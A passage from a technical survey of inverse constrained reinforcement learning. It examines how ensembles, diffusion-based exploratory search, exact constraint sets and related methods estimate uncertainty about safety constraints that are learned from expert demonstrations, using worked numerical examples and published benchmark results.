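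Importance weighting is an alternative that takes less computation. If the shared policy was optimal under a constraint φ̄, the engineer can correct its trajectories for member m by weighting each one by φₘ(τ)/φ̄(τ) and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. In the example with the mean of 0.255, this lowers B's share for the second member from 65% to 7%, as it should.

The correction fails on long trajectories because the weight is a product over all the steps. Suppose a member's feasibilities differ from the shared ones by about 5% per step, independently across steps. Over 1,000 steps, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 2.5. If it is roughly normal, the effective sample size is about e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, of the batch size, so fifty trajectories give about as much information as four unweighted ones. With differences of 10% per step, a single trajectory dominates the batch. Importance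 weights therefore work best when the members nearly agree, but an ensemble is least useful in that case.

### What five members can miss

A small ensemble would describe the posterior only roughly, even if every member were an independent draw from the exact posterior. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation estimated from M draws has a relative error of about 1/√(2(M − 1)). A hypothesis with posterior probability p has probability (1 − p)ᴹ of being absent from the ensemble.

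| Members | Typical error in the estimated deviation | Chance of missing a hypothesis with 20% probability | Chance of missing one with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 24% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 16% | 1.2% | 36% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.001% | 8% |

If the posterior gives a 20% chance that a road is closed, then in about one in three ensembles of five, no member closes it and the members all agree about the road. Taking the highest of the five costs does not guarantee a cautious estimate either, because it falls below the posterior's 90th percentile in 59% of cases.

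Adding members would solve this problem if they were independent draws. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which applies ensembles to engineering simulations, warns that members that converge to highly correlated solutions give narrow estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. To illustrate, suppose each member's error has standard deviation σ and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The spread between members is then σ√(1 − ρ), while the error of their mean is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) for M members. With ρ = 0.9 and five members, the spread is 0.32σ, but the mean is typically off by 0.96σ. Fifty members would reduce that error only to 0.95σ.

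### Why members agree in the swamp

The cost networks in an ensemble are likely to make correlated errors, because they share the same architecture, objective and penalty. If we train five members to convergence on the three-action example, all five forbid both B and C, so their disagreement is zero. With a moderate penalty towards "allowed", all five forbid B and allow C, and their disagreement is still zero, even though the exact posterior leaves C almost undecided.

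In practice the gradient on C is so weak that training would probably stop long before this, leaving the members with roughly their initial outputs. Common initializations give outputs close to zero before the final sigmoid, and therefore feasibilities close to 0.5. If the outputs before the sigmoid vary by 0.1 between members, the feasibilities vary by only 0.025. Such a small spread would be read as near certainty that C is half allowed.

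Ensembles of other networks can collapse in a similar way. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, on eight datasets in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* In image classification, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more likelihood to test examples than a single network does. Their ensembles of graph classifiers gained less than 1%, because the separately trained members converged to very similar predictions. Ensembles of ten behaved like ensembles of five, and the gains were just as small on test data that differed from the training data.

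In one test, Vieira and colleagues used an ensemble to predict traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes rose at the measured points, whereas a Gaussian process became less certain away from them. On a measure that combines accuracy and uncertainty, the ensemble did much worse than a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every road. Vieira and colleagues attribute the ensemble's lack of diversity partly to the way its networks smooth information between neighbours. Ordinary cost networks don't do this, so the test doesn't measure how they behave, but it is a reason not to assume that an ensemble of them will be diverse.

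In a test closer to control, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) trained an ensemble of five policy networks, each with different initial weights and a different bootstrap sample, to copy an expert in a simulated car race. A learner then received a reward of +1 when the five networks disagreed little and −1 when they disagreed more than they did on 98% of the expert data. If the networks disagreed more off the demonstrated track, this reward would teach the learner to stay on it.

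With one demonstration, the best training checkpoint scored 61% or 112% more than plain copying, depending on the expert, but that checkpoint was chosen using the true race score. Performance later fell, and a learner trained on 20 demonstrations dropped from 802 points at its best checkpoint to 218 at the end. For learners with Beta-distributed actions, disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car was doing badly or leaving the track, so the reward was almost always +1. Larger ensembles and wider networks did not prevent the decline.

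Some of this failure may come from the formula for disagreement. Petrazzini and Antonelo multiply the members' covariance by the learner's action on both sides, so disagreement is almost zero for actions near zero, however much the five networks differ. The learners with normally distributed actions often sampled values outside the valid range, which increases the measured disagreement. Each configuration was also trained only once. Still, the ensemble had both usual sources of diversity, different initial weights and resampled data, and its disagreement did not reliably mark unfamiliar places.

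*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses an ensemble of dynamics networks and sets its threshold with conformal prediction on held-out familiar trajectories. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition, but it does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar transitions the filter flags. That share depends on whether the ensemble members disagree on those transitions, and a better threshold can't make up for a lack of disagreement.

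### Ways to keep members apart

*Randomized prior functions*, a technique from work on value networks, give each member a permanent source of difference. Member m computes its output before the sigmoid as

fₘ(s,a) + ω gₘ(s,a),

where gₘ is a random network that never trains, fₘ is an ordinary trainable network, and ω sets the scale of the random part. Where the demonstrations are informative, fₘ learns to offset gₘ. Elsewhere, a penalty on the weights of fₘ keeps it small, and the members continue to disagree because their random networks differ.

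In the three-action example, this could give the right answer for both B and C. If gₘ has a standard deviation of 1 across members, ω = 1.7 makes the feasibility of C almost uniform between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Training would still drive the feasibility of B close to 0 in every member. A smooth gₘ also gives neighbouring parts of the swamp similar feasibilities. But the engineer again chooses the width, since the standard deviation for C is 0.12 with ω = 0.5 and 0.42 with ω = 5. The engineer would also have to drop any penalty towards "allowed", because it pulls all members in the same direction.

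*Repulsive ensembles* train the members together and add a term that pushes their outputs apart. With two members, repulsion alone would drive C to 0 in one and 1 in the other, a spread of 0.5, so it needs a prior to balance it. The effect also depends on where the program measures the distance between members. Chenreddy and Delage describe a method for value networks that penalizes members whose outputs change in the same direction as the action changes. It averages this penalty over recorded state-action pairs. This makes members diverge for unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but the method does not compute the penalty at unfamiliar states.

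In the published scores that Upadhyay collected, that method averaged 92.9 over nine simulated robot tasks, against 83.5 for the same kind of ensemble without the diversity penalty. More than 70% of the difference comes from one hopping task, where the scores were 101.7 and 40.8. These scores measure policy quality, not whether the spread was the right size.

Two other recent proposals add diversity deliberately. *CubeDAgger* (2025) trains an ensemble of policies with limits on their disagreement, one of which stops all the members from matching the expert's action exactly. This makes it easier to set a threshold, but disagreement near the demonstrations then partly reflects the limit. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) observes that the disagreement in a standard ensemble comes from random initialization, and proposes distributionally robust training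 as another source of disagreement. Neither paper tests cost networks.

### A diffusion model in place of many policies

*Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces exploratory inverse constraint learning (ExICL), which looks for a diverse set of constraints that each explain the demonstrations, so that an engineer can choose among them. It avoids the central difficulty of cost ensembles, which is having to train a new policy for every candidate.

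The method first trains a diffusion model on a fixed dataset of expert and non-expert trajectories. Training adds random noise to these trajectories in small steps, and the model learns to remove it. The model can then turn pure noise into new trajectories that resemble the recorded ones.

To test a candidate constraint, the method guides this denoising. At every step it shifts the trajectory towards higher reward and lower cost, where the cost is −log φ(s,a) instead of the usual 1 − φ(s,a). The total cost of a trajectory is then −log φ(τ), and ideal guidance would produce trajectories with probability proportional to

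p_data(τ) · exp(r(τ)) · φ(τ)^λ,

where p_data is the distribution of recorded trajectories and λ is the weight on the cost. When λ is 1, this is the weighting in the ICRL likelihood multiplied by p_data. Each constraint gets its own nominal trajectories without a policy of its own. The cost network has to evaluate half-denoised trajectories along the way, so it also trains on noisy copies of the data.

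If the generated trajectory does not match an expert's, the method adds it to the nominal set, adjusts λ, and updates φ as usual. If it matches, the method stores the constraint and starts another search.

An extra term steers each search away from constraints already in the set. It also favours feasibilities close to 1, which keeps the constraints small. A coefficient δ controls how strongly it favours them. The method runs several searches for each of several values of δ, starting from the last constraint found for the previous value.

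Multiplying by p_data means that an ideal diffusion model never generates a trajectory over the lower bridge if no recorded trajectory takes it, however attractive the bridge is. In the three-action example, if the recorded data contain no choice of B, the planner generates A even under a constraint that allows B. This matches the expert, so the constraint passes, even though the ten choices favour a ban on B by 1.7 billion to one. The non-expert data must therefore include the tempting mistakes that the experts avoided.

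The stopping rule also affects which constraints enter the set. The algorithm as printed stops when one generated trajectory equals an expert trajectory. Exact equality almost never occurs in continuous spaces, so an implementation needs a tolerance, and a looser tolerance admits more constraints.

### What the exploratory searches found

Zhao and colleagues tested control performance in three mazes, with 100 runs and five random seeds. They used the constraint found under the largest δ, so the scores are for only one selected member of the set. Each entry gives the total cost, then the reward earned before any violation (at most 1). ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns constraints from recorded data.

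| Method | U-shaped maze | Maze with two walls | L-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 2.09 / 0.78 | 3.29 / 0.66 | 1.15 / 0.92 |
| ICSDICE | 0.02 / 0.95 | 1.20 / 0.78 | 0.14 / 0.62 |
| ExICL | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

On the simulated Half-Cheetah, which must not run backwards, ExICL earned a reward of 5,298 before any violation, with a cost of zero. ICSDICE earned 2,315, and the best-scoring baseline earned 3,829 but had a cost of 0.30. On a speed-limited Walker, ExICL earned 1,862 and ICSDICE 1,587. The two methods were about equal on an Ant with limited leg movements. Zhao and colleagues took the robot baseline scores from an earlier paper. They also report that ExICL needed the fewest data points to find its first valid constraint in the mazes.

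The ExICL paper compares the diversity of its constraints with that of two simpler methods. One adds random noise to the weights of a learned cost network. The other repeats the training from different random weights, and is the closest published method to a cost-network ensemble. Plots of the predicted costs show that ExICL's constraints differ more from one another than those from either alternative. This fits the evidence from other networks that random initialization provides limited diversity.

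In the plots, total costs vary much more along trajectories that violate the true constraint than along expert trajectories. Zhao and colleagues explain that a valid constraint must keep the experts' costs below a threshold near zero, while the cost of a violation can be anything above it. So some of the measured diversity may have little practical meaning. For example, two constraints that assign a trajectory costs of 5 and 10 give it feasibilities of 0.007 and 0.00005, so both forbid it.

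The comparison also leaves out trajectories that neither the experts nor the planner would take. The diversity term has the same limitation because it averages only over generated trajectories. If none of these enters the swamp, the method does not directly reward finding one constraint that allows the swamp and another that forbids it.

On the robots, different constraints in the set led to visibly different behaviour. The Half-Cheetah ran different distances, and the Walker lifted its foot higher under one constraint, so the constraints are not copies of one another. The differences also raise a doubt about verification, because every valid constraint is supposed to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Either the experts' task has several equally good solutions or the test for matching the expert is fairly loose.

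### Members without weights

A generated set does not assign probabilities to its constraints. If ExICL finds ten constraints and seven forbid the swamp, it does not follow that the posterior probability that the swamp is forbidden is 70%. Ten more searches with a stronger preference for small constraints might all allow it, and the share would fall to 35% with no new evidence. The term that pushes constraints apart makes counting even less reliable because it favors unusual constraints.

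An engineer could in principle turn the set of constraints into a posterior by weighting each one by its likelihood times its prior, divided by the probability density with which the search finds it. These weights are hard to compute because the likelihood contains the normalizing term Z(φ) and the search density is unknown, since each search depends on the results of earlier ones. An engineer who uses knowledge of the task to pick a constraint is in effect setting the weights by hand.

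Even a perfect set would discard some evidence. If B and C can each be allowed or forbidden in the three-action example, exactly two constraints are consistent with the data, because A is the expert's best action whenever B is forbidden, whether or not C is allowed. With equal prior weight on these two constraints, the maximum entropy posterior probability that C is allowed is 48% after ten choices of A. If C's reward were −0.5 instead of −5, the set would stay the same, because A would still be better than C. But a noisily optimal expert would often choose C if it were allowed, so the same ten choices would reduce the probability to 0.9%.

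For small enough problems, the set of constraints consistent with the demonstrations can be computed exactly. Chou and colleagues do this for box-shaped constraints. They solve an optimization problem that returns the largest block of consistent box positions, remove that block from the search space, and repeat until nothing remains. They prove that the search ends after finitely many rounds and covers every consistent constraint.

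Exact and generated sets differ in this coverage. A route that is safe under every constraint in Chou and colleagues' exact set is also safe under the true constraint, provided that constraint has the assumed shape and the demonstrations are locally optimal. ExICL generates its set by searching, which can miss the true constraint, so a route that is safe under every constraint it found may still be unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) notes that the exact set's guarantee is hard to extend to suboptimal experts, although the estimates still tended to be cautious in practice.

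Chou and colleagues add a prior to the set, which supplies the missing weights. In one of their experiments, planning with a finite sample of constraints led to more violations than planning with the whole set. A simulated quadrotor carried a load of uncertain mass past an obstacle of uncertain size, and the set had seven parameters. Planning with the whole set led to an average of 0.54 constraint violations. A planner that sampled constraints and obeyed them all, stopping when another would make the task impossible, averaged 1.30. One that avoided only regions known to be unsafe averaged 9.10.

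An ensemble planner would resemble the sampling version, but it could choose which samples to satisfy instead of obeying them all. The test constraints were drawn uniformly from the consistent set, as the prior assumes, so the experiment measures how useful a correct belief is and does not test whether the belief is correct.

An exact set can also become empty, which usefully signals that the assumptions behind it have failed. In another experiment, a robot arm hit a box that the engineers had not modelled. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the collision, so the program added a second box to its description of the constraint. A flexible cost network can nearly always fit such data, so an ensemble of them would give no comparable signal.

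*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) constructs a set of safe policies instead of a set of constraints. It describes each policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as time spent on each road, and assumes that the unknown costs are linear in these totals. Any weighted average of safe demonstrations is therefore safe. If one expert spends 10 minutes on a road and another spends 30, and they agree on every other feature, a policy that spends 20 minutes there and matches them on the rest is safe. No expert enters the swamp, so a policy that does lies outside all such averages, and the method excludes it without estimating how likely it is to be dangerous.

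Even without reliable weights, disagreements within a set or an ensemble can help choose what to ask the experts next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does this with a Gaussian process model of the constraint. It chooses start and goal states for new demonstrations so that the expert's route will reduce the uncertainty. For the swamp, the learner could ask for a trip between two points on opposite sides. The shortest route would then cross the swamp, so a detour would be strong evidence that the swamp is forbidden. In the three-action example, this is like raising the reward of C from −5 to 2 and forbidding B. Ten more choices of A would then lower the posterior mean for C from about 0.5 to 0.017.

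## What the training loop corrects and what it leaves wrong

An ensemble, a Beta network and a dropout network can all be confidently wrong, but in ICRL each would be part of a training loop that repeatedly compares the learner with the experts. If the cost network wrongly rates a rewarding place as safe, the next policy goes there, its trajectories become nominal data, and the next update raises the cost. This correction is one reason a method can train good policies with a poor posterior, but it only happens in places where reward draws the policy.

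### Three updates with numbers

In the three-action example, the expert always chose A (reward 0) over B (reward 2) and C (reward −5). Suppose B and C are both forbidden, but the cost network initially assigns them feasibilities of b = c = 0.99, meaning they are almost certainly allowed. In each round, the learner trains a policy under the current constraint. For each action, the update then subtracts the learner's share of choices from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a step size of 2, and adds the result to the logarithm of the action's feasibility.

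At the start, the learner chooses B with probability

7.389 × 0.99 / (1 + 7.389 × 0.99 + 0.0067 × 0.99) = 0.879.

The expert never chose B, so log b falls by 2 × 0.879 = 1.758, and b drops from 0.99 to 0.17. The next policy chooses B less often, so the next update to log b is smaller.

| | Feasibility of B | Learner's choices of B | Feasibility of C | Learner's choices of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
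| Start | 0.99 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.08% |
| After update 1 | 0.17 | 56% | 0.988 | 0.29% |
| After update 2 | 0.056 | 29% | 0.983 | 0.47% |
| After update 3 | 0.031 | 19% | 0.973 | 0.53% |

After three updates, B is close to its exact posterior mean of 0.017, while C has hardly changed. These updates use exact probabilities. If the learner instead sampled a hundred choices per round, there would be a 43% chance that none of the three batches contained C. Even with exact gradients, C would need more than 70 further updates to reach 0.5. If its reward were −20, like that of a long detour, it would need about 240 million.

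High certainty can also delay the correction of B. Many cost networks produce φ by passing a raw output through a sigmoid, which multiplies the gradient on that output by 1 − φ. At φ = 0.99, the gradient becomes a hundred times smaller. With the same step size, b would take about 60 updates to fall to 0.5, instead of dropping below 0.5 on the first. Optimizers that rescale small gradients shorten this delay.

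Later training can also undo this repair, because once the policy avoids B, new nominal batches rarely contain it, and a penalty that favours "allowed" may raise B's feasibility again. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by comparing the experts with the average of all learner policies so far. Over the three rounds above, B makes up 58% of that average, although the third policy chose it only 29% of the time.

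A cautious policy also slows the correction. Suppose B has a mean feasibility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, and the engineer subtracts a margin of 1.5 standard deviations before training the policy. The learner then chooses B 33% of the time instead of 79%, so evidence against B accumulates less than half as fast. In a simulator, where violations do no harm, it may be better to use the mean during the loop and subtract the margin only for the final policy.

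### A ban that no visit can lift

Now suppose that C is allowed, but the network rates it as almost certainly forbidden, with a feasibility of 0.01. Once the learner has stopped choosing B, it chooses C about seven times in 100,000, so it almost never tests that rating.

The expert's share of C is zero, so the expert's share minus the learner's can never be positive, and every visit by the learner lowers c further. Only a prior, a penalty or a visit by the expert can raise c. If one demonstration in ten took C, log c would rise by 0.2 per update, and c would pass 0.5 after about 20 updates.

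This error barely affects performance on the original task. Experts who pursue reward already take the best allowed route, so banning places they didn't visit seldom rules out anything useful. The error becomes harmful when a new task makes one of those places worth visiting.

### Opposite beliefs with the same score

The table shows what three learners choose on the original task and after an engineer raises the reward of C from −5 to 2. All three have ruled out B, but they disagree about C.

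| Feasibility of C | Choices of C at reward −5 | Choices of C at reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.66% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.34% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 7% |

If C is forbidden, the first learner has a 51% chance of completing 100 test runs of the original task without a violation. After the change, it breaks the rule in almost 90% of runs. If C is allowed, the third learner looks just as good before the change but misses most of the new reward afterward. Violation rates in the training environment, such as those in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, can't show the difference between these learners.

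In the middle row, the policy uses the correct posterior mean and still enters C most of the time. A correct posterior helps only if someone uses its standard deviation of 0.29, for instance to ask the experts about C before changing the task. A policy that depends only on the expected cost goes to the same places even when the standard deviation is wrong, so its trajectories cannot expose the error.

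Other changes can also expose a wrong belief. If a robot starts on the far side of the swamp, the shortest way home may be through it. Stronger wind may blow a robot off the road into states that the training policy never reached. Learning offline, from a fixed dataset, prevents this correction even for tempting places. If the dataset contains no choice of B, B's estimated feasibility can stay at 0.99.

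### New rewards and reused penalties

Most ICRL research applies the learned constraint only in the environment that produced it, as Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An early exception is the transfer test by Anwar and colleagues, in which an adversarial variant's constraint prevented violations but reduced the new agents' reward. The point mass in that test earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10. About 40% of the circle lies in the forbidden region x < −3, and an over-strict constraint could block useful movement in many places on the rest.

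Yue and colleagues ask whether ICRL needs a separate constraint. The alternative they study, inverse reward correction, adds a term to the known reward so that the expert's behaviour becomes optimal without one. They show with two paths how this can fail. The first path earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the second earns 1. The expert takes the second. A correction of −1.1 at the unsafe state explains this choice, because it lowers the first path's reward to 0.9. In a new environment where the paths earn 2.1 and 0.9, the same correction lowers the first path's reward only to 1.0, so the agent takes the unsafe path. A hard constraint would still exclude the unsafe state, however large the reward.

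Reward correction and cost learning were tested on four 7-by-7 grids. In the source environments, reaching the goal earned 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the target environments, the goal earned 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four grids, and random moves rose to 10%. Reward correction learned faster in the source environments, but its policies entered forbidden cells in the targets. With the learned costs, violations fell to zero and reward approached the expert's.

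This is good evidence against reusing a penalty of fixed size. Multiplying the goal's reward by seven also multiplies the advantage of a forbidden shortcut by seven, so the old penalty no longer outweighs it. The experiment is less informative about the swamp, because the reward stayed at the goal and so the tempting shortcuts were much the same in both environments.

The theory has a similar limit. Yue and colleagues prove that, under a hard constraint, any feasible cost function blocks the actions that would beat the expert's reward in both the source and the target. Action C does not beat it in the source, so the guarantee doesn't cover C. Their conditions for a feasible cost give no extra expected cost to actions that experts skipped and that offer no more reward, so C is allowed by definition. A second theorem, on how much reward the new policy loses, assumes that every policy visits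 every feasible state with some minimum frequency. This excludes the unvisited region from the analysis.

Modelling the constraint separately also has drawbacks. The bound on the number of samples for ICRL is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. Both figures are upper bounds, so ICRL may not actually need a hundred times as many samples. The safety guarantee also disappears when the budget is positive, because the policy can then trade cost against reward.

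### Whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) view the simpler approach more favourably in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. ICRL normally optimizes the cost c, the policy, and the multiplier λ that weighs cost against the reward r. The policy depends on c and λ only through r − λc. If the family of possible costs contains every positive multiple of each member, the cost network can learn λc directly, which leaves an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem with part of the reward already known.

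The comparison with the point-estimate and adversarial methods used the benchmark's five robot tasks, with five seeds and 5 million environment steps. The basic version violated the constraints less often than the point estimate on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned more reward on all four. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the Half-Cheetah demonstrations violated the constraints, the improved version again tended to earn more than the point estimate, but only the difference at 20% was statistically significant. Both methods had almost no violations there.

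On these tasks, the simpler approach does at least as well as a point estimate. Hugessen and colleagues left out the Beta method, variational ICRL, so the results do not show whether the simpler approach matches it. They also trained policies with soft actor-critic, while the baselines used PPO. That difference may explain part of the gain, although the point-estimate method did worse in their tests with soft actor-critic than with PPO. Results varied widely between seeds.

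The largest improvement came from a penalty on the squared cost of expert trajectories. It keeps costs near zero where experts went and does not constrain them elsewhere. This avoids the preference for "allowed" that Anwar and colleagues applied everywhere, but it leaves the cost of the swamp to be determined only by the network's extrapolation.

Hugessen and colleagues argue that the simplification does not hurt transfer, because an engineer can reuse the learned function as a constraint and fit a new multiplier for the new task. This would solve the two-path problem, since with a cost of 1.1 at the unsafe state and a budget of zero, the first path stays forbidden however high its reward. The failure that Yue and colleagues found comes from keeping the old penalty size, which this procedure avoids. But Hugessen and colleagues did not run a transfer experiment.

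When the reward is also unknown, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits the inferred reward into a task-specific part and a remainder that should apply to all tasks, and reuses the remainder as the constraint.

### What a constraint learned from trucks means for a car

A constraint can transfer badly even when demonstrations are plentiful. A truck travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 150 metres to stop. No safe demonstration shows the truck at that speed 100 metres from an obstacle, because it would be certain to crash. ICRL will therefore mark that state as forbidden, although the truck has not yet hit anything.

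Qadri and colleagues define the failure set as the set of crashed states, and the backward reachable tube as the larger set of states from which a crash is inevitable. They prove that avoiding either set gives the same optimal policies, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. They also prove that one exact round of constraint learning recovers the tube. The learned cost of a state is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, so it becomes infinite wherever the expert never goes.

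The proof assumes an expert random enough to visit every state outside the tube. With a finite set of demonstrations, the ratio is also infinite at any state that the learner visits but the experts happened to miss. Using many tasks reduces this problem but can't remove it for states that the experts have no reason to visit in any task.

Qadri and colleagues simulated a car steering around a circular obstacle of radius 1. One version of the car had speed and turning controls of up to 1.5, and a less agile version was limited to 0.7. Each version supplied demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs. Plots of the learned constraints resembled the tubes computed by a numerical solver, including the larger tube of the less agile car. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage by the experts. According to the caption, their published classification scores compare the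 learned sets with the obstacle, not the tube, so the plots are the main evidence that the learned constraints match the tubes.

They then work out what happens when the dynamics change, without running that experiment. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops from 30 metres per second in 75 metres. Under the truck's constraint, the car would stay 150 metres away, which is safe but wasteful.

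Qadri and colleagues also seem too pessimistic in expecting a moderately agile robot's constraint to make a clumsier robot overly cautious. If the clumsy robot's controls are a subset of the agile robot's, as in their experiment, the agile robot could follow any path that keeps the clumsy one safe. No state on such a path lies in the agile robot's tube, so avoiding that tube rules out none of the clumsy robot's safe paths. The greater danger is a safety filter that checks only the current state. It would accept a truck 100 metres from an obstacle because a car could stop in that distance, even if the truck could not.

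More data can therefore make the posterior more certain about a constraint without making the constraint more transferable. Thousands of truck demonstrations would justify near certainty that 100 metres is too close for a truck. The same posterior would be wrong for a car, and more truck data would only narrow it. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. This method could still forbid the swamp if all the experts avoided it for lack of interest.

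### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

Two methods from 2026 make a direct assumption about undemonstrated states instead of using a posterior over constraints. SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assumes that such states are probably unsafe. It changes the Q-value, the expected total future reward after a policy takes an action in a state.

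A discriminator network first estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The Q-value accumulates the ordinary reward in familiar states and the logarithm of that probability in unfamiliar ones (−4.6 for a probability of 0.01). A further term lowers the Q-value of an unfamiliar state whenever it exceeds a target taken from the most similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the least similar state, presumably by mistake.) The policy may still cross unfamiliar states, but their estimated value should not be higher than that of familiar ones.

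This rule treats the lion's bridge and the swamp alike, as a pseudo-count based only on density does, but that is a sensible default for a cautious robot. The rule also relies on the discriminator classifying the swamp as unfamiliar. The discriminator trains on states from experts and the learner, so its output in the swamp is another extrapolation.

The paper compares SafeQIL with the Beta method on four simulated tasks, using 40 human demonstrations per task and three seeds. The table gives the average reward, then the safety cost.

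| Task | SafeQIL | Beta method | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals past hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL earned more reward than the Beta method on three tasks, and the Beta method had the lower average cost on three. Some of these averages are very uncertain. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across seeds was 73, larger than the average itself. Neither method came close to the humans' record of no violations. On the first task, removing SafeQIL's cap on Q-values lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but raised the standard deviation from 3 to 14, so the cap seems to make training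 steadier rather than safer on average. All these tests used the tasks the methods were trained on, so they don't show what happens when a new reward leads the agent into the swamp.

### Learning without rollouts

The other method replaces the learner's visits with ones predicted by a model. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* trains this dynamics model on expert data alone. It takes short stretches of a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions, and predicts where the altered actions would lead. If an altered stretch would earn more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of future reward, the method treats the stretch as violating a constraint and raises the learned cost along it.

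The reasoning is valid if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, because an optimal expert turns down a better option only when it is infeasible. In the three-action example, the method would label B infeasible and give C no label, because C earns less than A. It would correct B, as the loop does, but without anyone choosing B in the real world, and the network would still have to extrapolate to C.

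If an expert drives slightly worse than it could, the method may mistake a harmless improvement for a violation. The dynamics model may predict impossible rewards when the altered actions fall outside the data. The proof shows only that at least one step of a better stretch is infeasible, but the training loss raises the average cost of all its steps. Some feasible states may therefore become costly, though the paper reports that most of the states flagged this way were infeasible.

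On five simulated robot tasks with ten seeds, the method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also learned its constraint from 200,000 transitions generated by suboptimal policies. On one Ant task, the method violated the constraint on 3 steps per thousand, compared with 88 for ICSDICE, but its reward was about 10% lower.

The paper's maze experiments come closer to testing undemonstrated places, because they compare the learned constraint with the truth at every point of a 161-by-161 grid. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true unsafe regions, divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over four mazes, it was 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. To put the methods on a common scale, the test marks the 15% of points with the highest predicted cost in each map as unsafe. The score can therefore show whether forbidden places rank above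 allowed ones, but not how certain the predictions are.
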